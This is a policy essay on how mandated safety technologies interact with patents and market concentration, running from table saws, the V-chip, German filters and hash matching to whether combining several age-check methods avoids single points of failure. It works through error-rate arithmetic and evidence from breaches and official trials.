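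CPSC's *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023) revised a proposal from 2017. Under the revised proposal, a saw could cut no more than 3.5 mm into a test probe that moved into the spinning blade at one metre per second. CPSC based this limit on a finding by UL, a US standards body, that finger cuts up to 4 mm deep usually heal without complications, and subtracted half a millimetre because the probe lacks an outer layer of skin. The proposal was almost purely a performance standard. It didn't mention a brake or specify what the probe was made of, so a saw that detected fingers by heat or with a camera could also pass.

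The agency had already seen a voluntary standard fail to reduce blade injuries. UL's standard had required a better blade guard since 2010, but emergency departments treated about 30,100 blade injuries that year and 30,000 in 2021. Users often removed the guards. UL voted in 2015 and 2016 on proposals to limit the depth of cut, and both proposals failed.

The open wording didn't bring in many competitors, because SawStop held more than 100 patents. Bosch had built a rival saw, the REAXX, that dropped the blade below the table. In the agency's tests, the REAXX cut 1.8 to 2.5 mm into the probe and SawStop's saw cut 1.5 to 2.8 mm, so both would have passed. But SawStop had complained to the US International Trade Commission, which found that Bosch infringed two patents and banned imports of the REAXX in January 2017. The only other rival the agency found was an option on an Austrian company's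 sliding saws, which cost more than $25,000.

The agency estimated what the rule would do to the market:

| | If costs are low | If costs are high |
|---|---|---|
| Added manufacturing cost per bench saw, the cheapest type | $193 | $651 |
| Fall in yearly sales of bench saws | 97,917 (19%) | 297,231 (57%) |
| Fall in yearly sales of all table saws | 110,827 (17%) | 329,874 (about 50%) |
| Yearly benefits minus costs | $2.32 billion | $1.28 billion |

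The benefits are large because the agency put the average cost of a blade injury at about $80,650, mostly for pain and suffering. The last row is probably a little high. The agency assumed that the technology would prevent 90% of the harm, but the final calculation seems to use the figures for a system that prevents all of it. Correcting this gives roughly $1.1 billion to $2.1 billion, which is still a strong case for the rule.

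The estimates leave out royalties, the cost that a monopoly would push up. The agency treated royalties as money moving from one company to another, which is standard in a cost-benefit analysis, and said it couldn't estimate them. But buyers would still pay them through higher prices. On the agency's figures, each extra $50 on the price of a bench saw would cut sales by more than 20,000 a year. Sales could therefore have fallen more than the table shows, depending on what SawStop charged.

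Seven of the 23 companies that supplied table saws were small. Developing a new system would have cost each of them between several hundred thousand and several million dollars, so most would have needed a licence from a competitor. The agency expected those that couldn't get one on acceptable terms to leave the market. The SBA Office of Advocacy (2024), which speaks for small businesses within the US government, predicted that most, if not all, small manufacturers would leave. The agency considered exempting the larger saws that most small manufacturers sell, but that would have left more than a third of the injuries unaddressed.

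The agency admitted that the existing suppliers might have significant market power "for a period of time". In response, it gave manufacturers 36 months to comply, instead of the usual 180 days or less, and hoped that the rule would encourage new designs. It had no legal power to license patents or control prices.

On 28 February 2024 SawStop (2024) offered to give one patent to the public on the day a rule took effect. Opponents had called that patent, which runs until 2033, their main obstacle. Feldman and Dziak (2024), in *Statement of Commissioners Peter A. Feldman and Douglas Dziak*, were unimpressed. At a hearing, SawStop's chief executive had said "We are not a gatekeeper" but declined to commit to licensing the company's other patents. In May SawStop sued the Austrian company Felder over three of those other patents.

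The offer would have removed the patent that competitors complained about most, but a manufacturer that redesigned its saws relying on it could still have been sued over the other patents in the portfolio. Stanley Black & Decker, which makes DeWalt saws, wanted the agency to put conditions on holders of essential patents if it adopted the rule, according to ToolGuyd's *Companies Allege SawStop Refused to License Safety Tech*. A bill in Congress would have delayed any rule until five years after SawStop's patents expired or became open to other manufacturers.

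Feldman had voted against the proposal in 2023, warning of a harmful monopoly, and was running the agency when it dropped the rule in August 2025. The withdrawal took effect on 29 September (Federal Register, 2025), so the agency would have to start again with a new proposal to revive the rule. Ferguson (2025), the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, backed the withdrawal and called SawStop the technology's "sole patent holder". That overstates SawStop's position, since Felder had developed its own system, though SawStop was suing over it.

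The table saw rule never took effect, so its effect on the market was never observed. ENR's *Safety Commission Drops Planned Consumer Table Saw Rule* reports that SawStop still dominates sales of finger-detecting saws. Its cheapest model costs about $899, while comparable saws without the technology cost $129 to $599. SawStop and Bosch eventually reached an agreement, but Bosch never resumed sales of the REAXX. The patents therefore concentrated the market for safer saws even without a mandate. A mandate would have extended SawStop's advantage to the rest of the market by removing the cheap alternatives. The rule was meant to reduce injuries, and the National Consumers League's *NCL Blasts FTC for Undermining Table Saw Safety Standards* cites about 4,000 amputations a year.

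### The V-chip

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 required every television with a screen of 13 inches or more to let viewers block programmes by their rating. Congress also fixed part of the design by requiring the rating to be sent in "line 21", a part of the analogue signal that viewers don't see and that already carried captions for deaf people.

In *Technical Requirements to Enable Blocking of Video Programming based on Program Ratings* (1998), the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) wrote two Electronics Industry Association standards into its rules, one for sending data on line 21 and one for coding the ratings. Everyone who commented supported them. Half of each manufacturer's models had to comply by July 1999, and all of them by January 2000.

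Television makers had little trouble agreeing on a common format, because every company had to include the feature and none owned it. The ratings caused more trouble. The broadcasters, the cable industry and the film studios had written their own voluntary system, with labels such as TV-PG and TV-14, and the FCC required televisions to read those labels and the film industry's existing ones. A service called OKTV wanted to offer ratings based on medical and social research into what harms children at each age. The FCC encouraged manufacturers to support other systems but refused to require this, because extra systems would make televisions more expensive and harder to program. OKTV could still have sold its ratings through a separate box.

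The FCC also refused to accept blocking by date, time and channel as a substitute. Some televisions already offered this, but parents would have had to study the listings and block programmes one by one. The V-chip rule therefore entrenched one method and one set of labels, most of them written by the companies whose programmes were being rated.

Toshiba asked the FCC to examine the patents on blocking technology and override them if possible. The FCC saw no evidence of unreasonable royalties and left the matter to the market. The industry association had looked for patents on the rating format and found none. Its members had to license any they held on fair terms.

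In 2004 the FCC required digital televisions to have an "open" V-chip that could handle rating systems introduced later. Tri-Vision, a Canadian company, said it was the only company with a patent that fit the new rule and expected a "windfall" from manufacturers. According to TV Technology's *Tri-Vision Responds to CEA Petition on DTV V-Chip Implementation*, the Consumer Electronics Association then asked the FCC to look into the patents. Crockford (2004) reports that the association reminded the FCC of the agency's long-standing position that its rules must not support a patent monopoly. Tri-Vision promised to charge reasonable royalties. Wi-LAN, a patent-licensing company, later bought Tri-Vision's V-chip patents and collected royalties from television makers.

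Open rules are not always safer than narrow ones. The narrow rule of 1998 relied on a format that nobody had patented, but the later rule, which was meant to leave room for better rating systems, gave a patent holder something to sell.

Next TV's *V-Chip Encoding Deemed Successful* reports that all four major networks were soon sending ratings, and that all but three of the top 40 cable channels were doing so or planned to. The FCC enforced the V-chip rule on digital sets, reaching settlements with Funai in 2008 and Pinnacle Systems in 2009.

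Few parents used the V-chip. In a 2004 survey by the Kaiser Family Foundation, a health-policy charity, 15% of parents said they had ever used one. Another 39% had bought a television since 2000 but didn't think it had a V-chip, although the law required one in nearly every new set. Televisions came with the blocking switched off, so parents had to know about the feature, find it and set it up.

The FCC had allowed its staff to update the reference when a new edition of the main standard came out. But in 2018 the FCC's rules still named the two original analogue standards, nine years after full-power American stations had stopped broadcasting in analogue.

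### Filter software in Germany

Germany's youth-media treaty offers some websites an alternative to checking ages. Suppose that a site shows violent films suitable only for people aged 16 and over. It can attach a machine-readable age label to its pages, which filter software on a child's computer can read. If the authorities have recognised a filter program as suitable, a site that labels its pages for that program has met its duty. It doesn't matter whether the child's parents have installed the filter. (Pornography sites can't use this option and have to verify age.)

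The treaty took effect in 2003, but the KJM, the regulator that also assesses age-verification systems, didn't recognise a filter until February 2012. It then recognised two, one from Deutsche Telekom and one from JusProg, a non-profit association that gives its program away. Nobody had to pay a patent holder. Filters were scarce because they were hard to build and earned almost nothing. They had to handle the whole web, including foreign sites without German labels. Parents weren't used to paying for them, and the websites that gained the legal protection didn't have to buy anything.

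A 2016 revision of the treaty gave the initial assessment of filter programs to the industry's self-regulation bodies and left the KJM the power to intervene if they exceeded their discretion. In March 2019 one of these bodies, the FSM, approved a version of JusProg. By then it was the only approved filter for the open web.

Two months later the KJM declared the approval invalid. The approved version worked only on Windows computers with the Chrome browser, and most teenagers were going online with phones. The FSM went to court, and that August a Berlin administrative court suspended the KJM's decision.

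The KJM was right that a filter can't protect children on their phones if it doesn't run there. But the decision would also have removed the legal protection of every site that relied on its labels, and those sites would have had to find another method, such as showing the material only late at night. The authorities had made these sites dependent on one free program without paying anyone to keep it up to date.

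The states have since moved the duty to the makers of operating systems that children commonly use. An amendment that took effect in December 2025 requires them to build in a setting that parents can switch on, with a transition period until December 2027. The setting should cover phones much better than JusProg did, but a handful of large companies will be responsible for it, and like the V-chip it will depend on parents turning it on.

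### Detecting images of child abuse

Online services find known images of child abuse mostly by hash matching. A hash is a short string of numbers calculated from a file. An ordinary hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, so services use "perceptual" hashes, which stay similar when someone resizes or recompresses a picture. The service compares the hash of each upload with hashes of images that analysts have confirmed as illegal, and flags close matches. This method can't detect new images.

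The best-known perceptual hash is PhotoDNA, which Microsoft developed with Hany Farid of Dartmouth College in 2009. It converts a picture to greyscale, shrinks it, divides it into a grid and records how the brightness changes in each part. Microsoft licenses it free of charge to organisations it approves. Facebook, Google and many other companies adopted it or similar tools voluntarily. US law requires companies to report child sexual abuse images they find, but not to search for them.

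PhotoDNA became the usual choice before any law required hash matching, partly because hotlines' lists of hashes were in its format. A service with a different algorithm can't use those lists unless somebody recalculates the hashes from the original images, which only the police and a few authorised organisations may lawfully keep. Meta released a free alternative, PDQ, in 2019, and the main hotlines now also supply hashes in its format. PDQ's code is public, so researchers can examine it, whereas Microsoft has kept PhotoDNA's details secret.

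Britain then added two legal measures. Ofcom's codes under the Online Safety Act recommend perceptual hash matching for certain services, including file-sharing services at high risk of hosting these images. The codes describe the method and let services choose the product. The Act also gives Ofcom a stronger power to order a service to use "accredited technology" to find child abuse content, even in private messages, or terrorism content that users post publicly.

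**How accreditation would work.** The Act sets out a sequence with several steps:

1. Ofcom advises the government on minimum standards of accuracy, and the Secretary of State approves and publishes them.
2. Ofcom, or a body that it appoints, accredits products that meet the standards.
3. Before ordering a particular service to use one, Ofcom has to obtain an expert's report on that service and warn the company.
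4. Ofcom then decides whether the order is necessary and proportionate, considering privacy, freedom of expression and whether something less intrusive would work.

Ofcom consulted on the standards in December 2024. It mainly proposed auditing how a developer had built and tested its product, and asked whether to add independent performance tests. An audit is cheaper than independent testing, and it avoids the problem that few people may lawfully hold the test images. But it relies on the developer's own results, which is a weakness when the product might scan millions of people's messages.

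The choice of accuracy measure also matters. Suppose, using invented figures, that people send 100 million images a day through a service, that 200 of them are illegal, and that an accredited tool catches 190 of those. If the tool also wrongly flags one innocent image in 100,000, it will raise about 1,000 false alarms a day. More than four in five of its alerts will then be wrong, even though the tool is more than 99.99% accurate overall. A minimum standard would have to limit false alarms separately, and the right limit would depend on how many images the service carries.

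Critics worry most about encrypted messaging. Companies that run end-to-end encrypted services, such as Signal and WhatsApp, can't read the messages, so the tool would have to inspect images on the user's phone before the app encrypts them. Security researchers argue that changing the list would let any such scanner search for other material. Signal said it would leave Britain rather than weaken its encryption. In September 2023 the minister, Lord Parkinson, told the Lords that Ofcom could order the use of a tool only where this was technically feasible and an accredited product existed. The Bill became law the following month, and Ofcom had still not used the power by the end of 2025.

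The power could favour particular suppliers even though the Act names none. If only two products were accredited, an order would in practice require a company to use one of them, and a company with a better tool of its own would have to get it accredited first. The Act also allows Ofcom to order a company to make its best efforts to develop or find a suitable tool, which is more flexible but leaves the company less sure what would satisfy Ofcom.

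### Which lessons apply to age checks

The table saw case is the strongest warning about patents, but it is the least like today's age-check market. One company could use its patents to block most rivals that met the saw standard. Websites can choose between face scans, bank records, documents and email checks, and 15 outside providers were supplying adult sites in four European countries in late 2025. A check also costs pennies, so even a large royalty would be unlikely to halve demand. The warning applies if a law narrows the choice, for instance by requiring a single form of zero-knowledge proof. A legislature that wants to do this should first find out who holds the patents, and require fair licences as a condition of naming the technology. The CPSC had no power to require such licences, and an offer from the patent holder was a poor substitute.

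The V-chip's low use is a bad sign for California's age signal, which also depends on an adult setting up the device properly. It is much weaker evidence about Ofcom's duties or Apple's filter in Britain, because those block adult material until somebody passes a check. The V-chip didn't collect personal data, so its history can't show how likely age checks are to leak it. Its ratings are a useful comparison for reusable proofs of age, because they show that a common format can put every manufacturer on an equal footing and still give one group control over what the labels mean. The equivalent for age checks would be a group of large platforms deciding which proofs are good enough.

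The German regulator that recognised two filters has approved dozens of age-verification concepts. The most likely explanation is that websites pay for age checks, while hardly anyone paid for filters. Commercial age-check vendors should therefore survive a demanding standard better than JusProg's competitors did. The free EU app is in a position closer to JusProg's, because someone has to keep paying to update it as phones change. A regulator that relies on such an app should test it on the devices children and adults use, and give sites time to switch if it withdraws approval.

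Hash matching shows that a product can become the default without a mandate, through free licences and a shared list. Age keys that many sites accept could spread the same way. The accreditation problem also partly applies to age checks, since small vendors may struggle to find enough young children for tests like New York's. People have no say in which scanner checks their images, but an age-check law could let them choose a certified tool, as the Open Rights Group proposes.

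## Whether several methods avoid a single point of failure

An age-check law that lets people choose between certified tools might also protect them when one breaks. AVPA made a similar argument when it objected that device-only checks would create a single point of failure, a component whose outage, breach or defeat disables the whole system. Using several methods protects a site against some failures but makes others more likely.

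Suppose that a pornography site relies entirely on one vendor's face scan. At least four things can go wrong:

- The vendor's servers go down on a Saturday night. ISO/IEC's standard requires the system to deny access by default, so adults can't get in until the vendor fixes the fault.
- Thieves break into the vendor's systems and copy whatever it has kept about the site's visitors.
- A teenager discovers that the scan accepts a video-game character's face, and tells everyone at school.
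- Some adults can't use the scan, for instance because they have no camera. (A document check would exclude different people, such as adults without a passport or driving licence.)

### Any one method, or all of them

A site with several methods can admit users who pass any one of them or only users who pass all of them, and these two arrangements have nearly opposite effects.

The table uses invented error rates for three methods. The combined figures assume that the errors are independent, meaning that when one method is wrong about a person, the others are no more or less likely to be wrong about that person.

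| | Minors who get in | Adults locked out |
|---|---|---|
| Face scan alone | 5% | 5% |
| Email check alone | 10% | 8% |
| Photo ID match alone | 2% | 10% |
| Must pass any one of the three | 16.2% | 0.04% |
| Must pass any two of the three | 0.78% | 1.6% |
| Must pass all three | 0.01% | 21.3% |

If passing any one method is enough, a minor who tries all three stays out only if they all refuse him. The chance of that is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.98, or 83.8%, so he has a 16.2% chance of getting in, compared with 10% against the weakest method alone. An adult stays out only if all three methods wrongly refuse her, and the chance of that is 0.05 × 0.08 × 0.10, or 0.04%.

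If the site requires all three, the chance that a minor fools every one of them is 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.02, or 0.01%. But an adult needs all three methods to get her age right. The chance of that is 0.95 × 0.92 × 0.90, or 78.7%, so more than a fifth of adults can't get in.

British sites mostly let users choose one method from several, so minors there are in the same position as the one with a 16.2% chance of getting through. Requiring two passes out of three looks like a good compromise in theory, but every adult would have to complete at least two checks and probably give data to two companies.

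Some of these figures depend more than others on the assumption that the methods fail independently. *Age Assurance Online* (Rescorla, Arnao and Cooper 2026), a technical assessment for the Knight-Georgetown Institute, explains why one can't simply multiply the error rates together. For example, someone who covers her face for religious reasons may be unable to use either a face scan or an ID match.

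In the worst case, every adult the face scan wrongly refuses also fails the other two checks. The site that accepts any one method then locks out 5% of adults instead of 0.04%. If the errors for minors overlap in the same way, the site that requires all three could let in up to 2% of minors instead of 0.01%. The unfavourable figures change much less. Regardless of how the errors overlap, the site that accepts any one method admits between 10% and 17% of the minors who try all three, and the site that requires all three locks out between 10% and 23% of adults. A legislator can therefore be sure of the drawbacks of combining methods, but the benefits depend on how different the methods are.

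Outages work the same way. Suppose three vendors are each down 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year, and their outages are unrelated. If users need to pass only one method, all three will be down together for about half a minute a year. If the site requires every method, it will be closed whenever any vendor is down, or about 260 hours a year. The European Commission's guidelines expect a reliable method to be continuously available, according to *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies*, so a platform that requires users to pass several methods would have trouble meeting them.

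### Splitting users among providers

Data breaches need a separate calculation, because a second provider can't undo a leak at the first.

Suppose a million people need an age check and every provider has a 2% chance of a serious breach each year. If one provider holds everyone's data, there is a 2% chance of losing a million records, so the expected loss is 20,000 records a year. If five providers hold 200,000 people's records each, the expected loss is 5 × 2% × 200,000, which is still 20,000. Each person's risk also stays at 2%.

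After the split, a single breach exposes at most a fifth as many people, but the chance of at least one breach somewhere rises from 2% to 9.6%. The public would read about leaks nearly five times as often. Most regulators would probably accept this trade-off, because a leak of a million people's identity documents would be very hard to put right.

The calculation assumes that each person's data stays with one provider. An adult who fails one provider's check and tries another leaves data with both, and her yearly risk rises to nearly 4%. If the site requires checks by three providers, the risk rises to nearly 6%.

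The 2% risk might also differ between providers. Five small companies may spend less on security than one large company. If each had a 3% risk, the expected loss would rise to 30,000 records. But a store of a million identity documents probably attracts more skilled thieves than a store of 200,000.

### Why separate methods fail together

Engineers have studied for decades how to build systems that keep working when a part fails. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, a computer runs all the versions at once, and the system uses the majority answer. The method depends on the teams making different mistakes.

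Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs for an imaginary missile-defence system, working from the same specification and without discussing the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the answers with those of a program they trusted.

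Six of the programs never failed, and the worst got 99% of the cases right. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same case about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and in two cases eight programs failed together.

The students had made mistakes on the same difficult parts of the problem. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which isn't true once a computer rounds the numbers. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different ways. Studying at different universities didn't prevent shared faults, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer had several faults in common with the others.

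Voting among three programs would still have cut the failure rate by a factor of about 19. From the published counts, a single program failed in about 700 cases per million on average, while at least two of three programs picked at random would have failed together in about 37. That is more than 30 times the rate of about one per million expected if failures had been independent.

Knight and Leveson cautioned that they had studied one small program and that N-version programming might still be useful. Its supporters still criticized the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it. Language models have revived interest in the technique by making programs much cheaper to write, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). But versions all written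 by one model may well share more mistakes than the students' programs did.

Age checks have difficult cases too. The think tank AEI reports that Australia's official trial found face estimation still had problems with darker skin tones and with people aged 16 to 20. So if one company's scan wrongly refuses an 18-year-old, another company's scan is more likely than usual to refuse her too, and offering her both doesn't help much.

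Vendors can also depend on the same component. If all three vendors in the outage example rent servers from one cloud company that is down for nine hours a year, the half a minute a year when all three are down becomes at least nine hours. Three vendors' apps might all use Google's Play Integrity service to check whether a phone is genuine, and an adult whose phone runs GrapheneOS would then fail all three checks. Two vendors that license the same face model will probably accept the same fake.

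Different methods can share a weak point. A face scan and a photo ID match both need live pictures from the user's camera. In an injection attack, the user bypasses the camera and sends the site fake video. Phone apps can use integrity checks to make this harder, but Rescorla and colleagues say that websites have nothing similar and probably won't soon. They also point out that imitating the particular person on an ID is harder than looking older in general. Anyone who can do the first can also do the second, so requiring a face scan as well as an ID match would hardly slow them down.

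Two other tricks work against many methods at once. A visitor who uses a virtual private network may never encounter any of the site's age checks. An adult can lend a child a credit card, an email account or an unlocked phone. In Australian research that Rescorla and colleagues cite, 34% of parents and carers were willing to help children get around the social media age limit.

Combining a check on the site with a block on the device adds protection because people bypass them in different ways. A virtual private network can get around the site's check but not the phone's block, and someone using a laptop without a block still has to pass the site's check. A teenager needs the laptop and the network to get around both. Many teenagers have both, but younger children are less likely to.

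Some direct evidence also suggests that variety helps against fakes. A Politecnico di Milano survey of adult sites found that no face-estimation provider withstood every test. In NIST's tests of how well face-recognition software spots fakes, the best system against one kind of attack wasn't among the top ten against another, and combining several algorithms gave somewhat better results. NIST's tests covered face recognition, though, not age estimation.

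### When everyone uses the same product

A component can also become a single point of failure for the whole market, even if no single site depends on it more than it should. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) made this argument about Microsoft Windows, which by its figures had more than 90% of the consumer market. It distinguished redundancy from diversity. Spare copies of a machine protect against random faults, because two machines rarely break down at the same moment, but not against an attack that spreads from one machine to the next, because every copy has the same flaw. The Slammer and Nimda worms spread so fast for this reason, and only a mixture of different systems would have contained them.

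The report's publisher was a trade association that had already campaigned against Microsoft's dominance, so it had an interest in the conclusion. But the distinction is useful for age checks. A backup server protects a vendor against a broken disk, but not against someone posting a video that explains how to fool its face scan, because the trick works on both servers and on every site that uses the product. One provider serves about half of the British adult sites that check age, so a single trick could defeat the checks on many of them.

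If the sites used ten different vendors, one vendor's outage or breach would affect far fewer people. But variety does much less to stop minors. A teenager who wants pornography doesn't need to get into every site, so if a trick works on only one vendor, he can go to a site that uses that vendor. For him, ten similar sites with ten different checks are like one site that accepts any of ten methods. Variety between sites would do more to protect services that aren't interchangeable, such as the chat app that all his friends use.

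### The Discord breach

The best-known leak of age-check documents so far came from a fallback method, the review of appeals about users' ages. In October 2025 Discord's *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (2025) disclosed that an intruder had broken into 5CA, a contractor that handled some of the chat service's customer support, and tried to extort a ransom. About 70,000 users may have had photos of their government ID exposed, which 5CA had because it reviewed the appeals. The intruder may also have obtained names, email addresses, messages to support staff and the last four digits of some credit cards.

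The hackers claimed to have more than two million ID photos, according to SecurityWeek's *Discord Says 70,000 Users Had IDs Exposed in Recent Data Breach*. Discord told The Record that the circulating numbers were wrong and part of the extortion attempt, and that it had stopped working with the contractor. Nobody outside Discord and the hackers has established whether the 70,000 figure or the hackers' figure is right.

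An appeal is a second method for people who disagree with the result of the first. It protects adults from exclusion, but Discord's appeals also created a new collection of documents at a company that mainly answered support messages. A regulator that inspected only Discord's age-check vendors could have missed that collection.

The breach is weak evidence about whether using several methods makes data safer. A single company handling both checks and appeals would still have needed documents from people who appealed, and thieves could have broken into that company. Separating checks from appeals may have limited the damage, since the intruder reached only people who had contacted support. If Discord had required an ID from everyone and 5CA had held the files, a similar break-in could have exposed far more people.

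### The Australian trial

Australia's government funded the largest official study of age-assurance products, which covered 48 providers, according to Biometric Update's *Takeaways from the final report on Australia's Age Assurance Technology Trial*. One volume of the trial's report, the Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part F* (2025), covers combining methods, which it calls successive validation. Typically, a system first checks something unobtrusive, such as how long an email address has been in use. If the result is unclear, the user provides a face scan, and if that is also unclear, an identity document.

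The trial found no substantial technological barrier to services in Australia using several methods in sequence. Eight providers demonstrated designs that combine several methods with a fallback, though most participants offered only one kind of check. The trial also found that a sequence can help people without formal ID, including some young people, recent migrants and First Nations Australians. For example, an adult who passes the email check does not have to show a document.

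But the trial never ran a complete sequence with real users. Its testers examined individual methods elsewhere in the project, but for combinations they interviewed providers, read descriptions of their systems and went through simulated user journeys. They did no stress tests at scale and no penetration testing of a whole sequence. So when the Age Check Certification Scheme calls successive validation "operationally effective", it is mostly judging designs. The trial did not measure the figures a legislator would most want, which are the equivalents of the 16.2% and the 0.04% in the invented example.

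Its finding on fairness has the same weakness. The trial reported no evidence of systemic demographic bias in the combinations it examined, but it hadn't formally tested how complete sequences perform for different groups. Few providers said they had checked whether their systems send some groups to the more intrusive steps more often. Some systems probably do, given the problems with darker skin tones.

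The trial's criteria also don't address whether methods fail independently, which is the kind of independence that matters for reliability. They follow the final draft of the ISO/IEC standard in calling for each method in a sequence to work on its own and produce its own result. The students' programs would easily have met that condition, but they still failed together.

One company can supply many methods, as Yoti did in the trial, where it offered twelve. A site that took all twelve would exclude very few adults, but a single outage at Yoti could disable every method. Other providers act as hubs that connect a site to several companies' checks. A hub makes it easier to switch when one company fails, but every check then depends on the hub.

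According to the trial, people near the age limit go through the most steps and so hand over the most data, and the risk to their privacy grows if services use the later steps routinely instead of as a last resort.

### Repeated attempts on social media

Some evidence from real use has since come from Australia, where large social media platforms have had to take steps from 10 December 2025 to keep under-16s from holding accounts. eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), a March compliance update from the country's online safety regulator, reported that some platforms had let under-16s repeat the same check until they got a result of 16 or over.

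Allowing retries can weaken an age check as much as adding another method. If a face scan wrongly passes a child 5% of the time and each attempt is independent, ten attempts give the child about a 40% chance of passing at least once. Real attempts on the same face aren't independent, and a child who looks ten will probably fail every time. But a 15-year-old can change the lighting, the angle or their make-up and learn from each refusal. The Australian trial calls this a hill-climb attack, and providers described defences such as limiting the number of attempts, which work only if the platform turns them on.

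The regulator's guidance expects a platform to move such users to a stronger method. Clayton Utz's *Social media minimum age restrictions* explains that repeating the same check isn't enough if there are still signs that the user is under 16. This is a sensible mixture of the two arrangements, because most people need to pass only one check, while a user whose behaviour suggests they are a child has to pass a more demanding one. However, it requires the platform to monitor how people behave, which creates its own privacy problems.

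The weakness of individual methods may not be the main reason children kept their accounts. Mediaweek reported that, among parents who said their child had an account before the rules began, about seven in ten said the child still had one on Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat and TikTok. The reason they gave most often was that the platform hadn't yet asked the child to verify their age. Adding a fourth or fifth method wouldn't help where a platform hasn't asked for verification.

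### Georgetown's advice to rule-makers

Rescorla and colleagues concluded in January 2026 that no single kind of evidence of age, such as a face or a government ID, is good enough on its own. Each kind either leads to too many errors or excludes too many people, and behaviour on a service can't reveal a new visitor's age. A practical system therefore needs several kinds, so that people who fail with one can try another.

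Adults also refuse different methods for different reasons. In a British poll that Rescorla and colleagues cite, 56% found an email check acceptable, but only 18% accepted using banking information and 17% a credit card. Chelsea Jarvie, a researcher at the University of Strathclyde, argues that people who watch pornography worry more about surveillance than about identity theft, so even a well-certified face scan will put many of them off. Biometric Update's *Age assurance growing out of one-tech-fits-all model to answer diverse needs* reports her view alongside that of Yoti, which sells a wide range of methods and also favours giving users a choice.

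In the Australian trial's model, the system starts with the method judged least intrusive and moves up to more intrusive ones. Rescorla and colleagues, in the Georgetown assessment, would let the user choose instead, because private methods often work for only some people. Someone with a digital ID that supports zero-knowledge proofs might prefer to use it straight away, but a fixed sequence would start with a scan of her face.

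Offering a choice may not keep the market diverse, because sites gain from picking a provider that has already verified most of their visitors, as they do with age keys. Rescorla and colleagues cite a survey by Minocha and colleagues, which found that in Texas and Georgia five companies held nearly three-quarters of the market, and Yoti alone was on more than half the sites. A breach at a provider that size would expose far more people than a breach at a smaller one.

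Their conclusion about signals strongly supports offering several methods to avoid excluding adults, but it comes from an analysis of how the methods work, not a test of any combination. It also doesn't suggest that several methods keep more minors out. Rescorla and colleagues say that users can keep trying different signals until one succeeds, and that finding a system's real false acceptance rate requires measuring how many minors all the signals together turn away.

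In July, *Age Assurance Rules* (Winecoff and Cooper, 2026) recommended that regulators require services to offer several methods based on different signals. The rules would set accuracy limits for each method and for the system as a whole. Limits and penalties would apply to wrongly refusing adults as well as wrongly admitting minors. Services would have to publish their test methods and results, and an independent assessor would check them.

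New York's rules show why the limit on the whole system matters. They allow each method to pass up to 15% of 17-year-olds. If a platform offered three methods, each at the limit and with independent errors, a 17-year-old who tried them all would have a 39% chance of passing at least one. Depending on how much the errors overlap, that chance could range from 15% to 45%. For 14- and 15-year-olds, three methods at the 2% limit, also with independent errors, would let in nearly 6%. A platform could therefore comply with every limit in the table while admitting far more minors than those limits suggest.

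Winecoff and Cooper accept that more methods give minors more ways to get through, but they think the benefit to adults can justify this because the aim should be to reduce harm, not to stop every minor. Their argument is easier to accept for New York's restrictions on personalised feeds than for pornography, where the law is meant to keep minors out altogether. A legislator who sees serious harm in each extra minor getting through could reasonably prefer fewer, stricter methods, with a good appeals process for adults.

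Their advice on appeals fits what went wrong at Discord. They say a service shouldn't demand substantially more personal data just because the first check made a mistake, and should keep data only long enough to deal with the appeal. An adult whose face scan fails could then try an email check before the service asked for a passport.

The advice covers using different kinds of evidence but not different suppliers. None of the fifteen recommendations would require a platform to check whether its methods share a vendor, a cloud host or an attestation service. A platform could follow all fifteen, buy five methods from one company, and lose all five if that company's servers went down.
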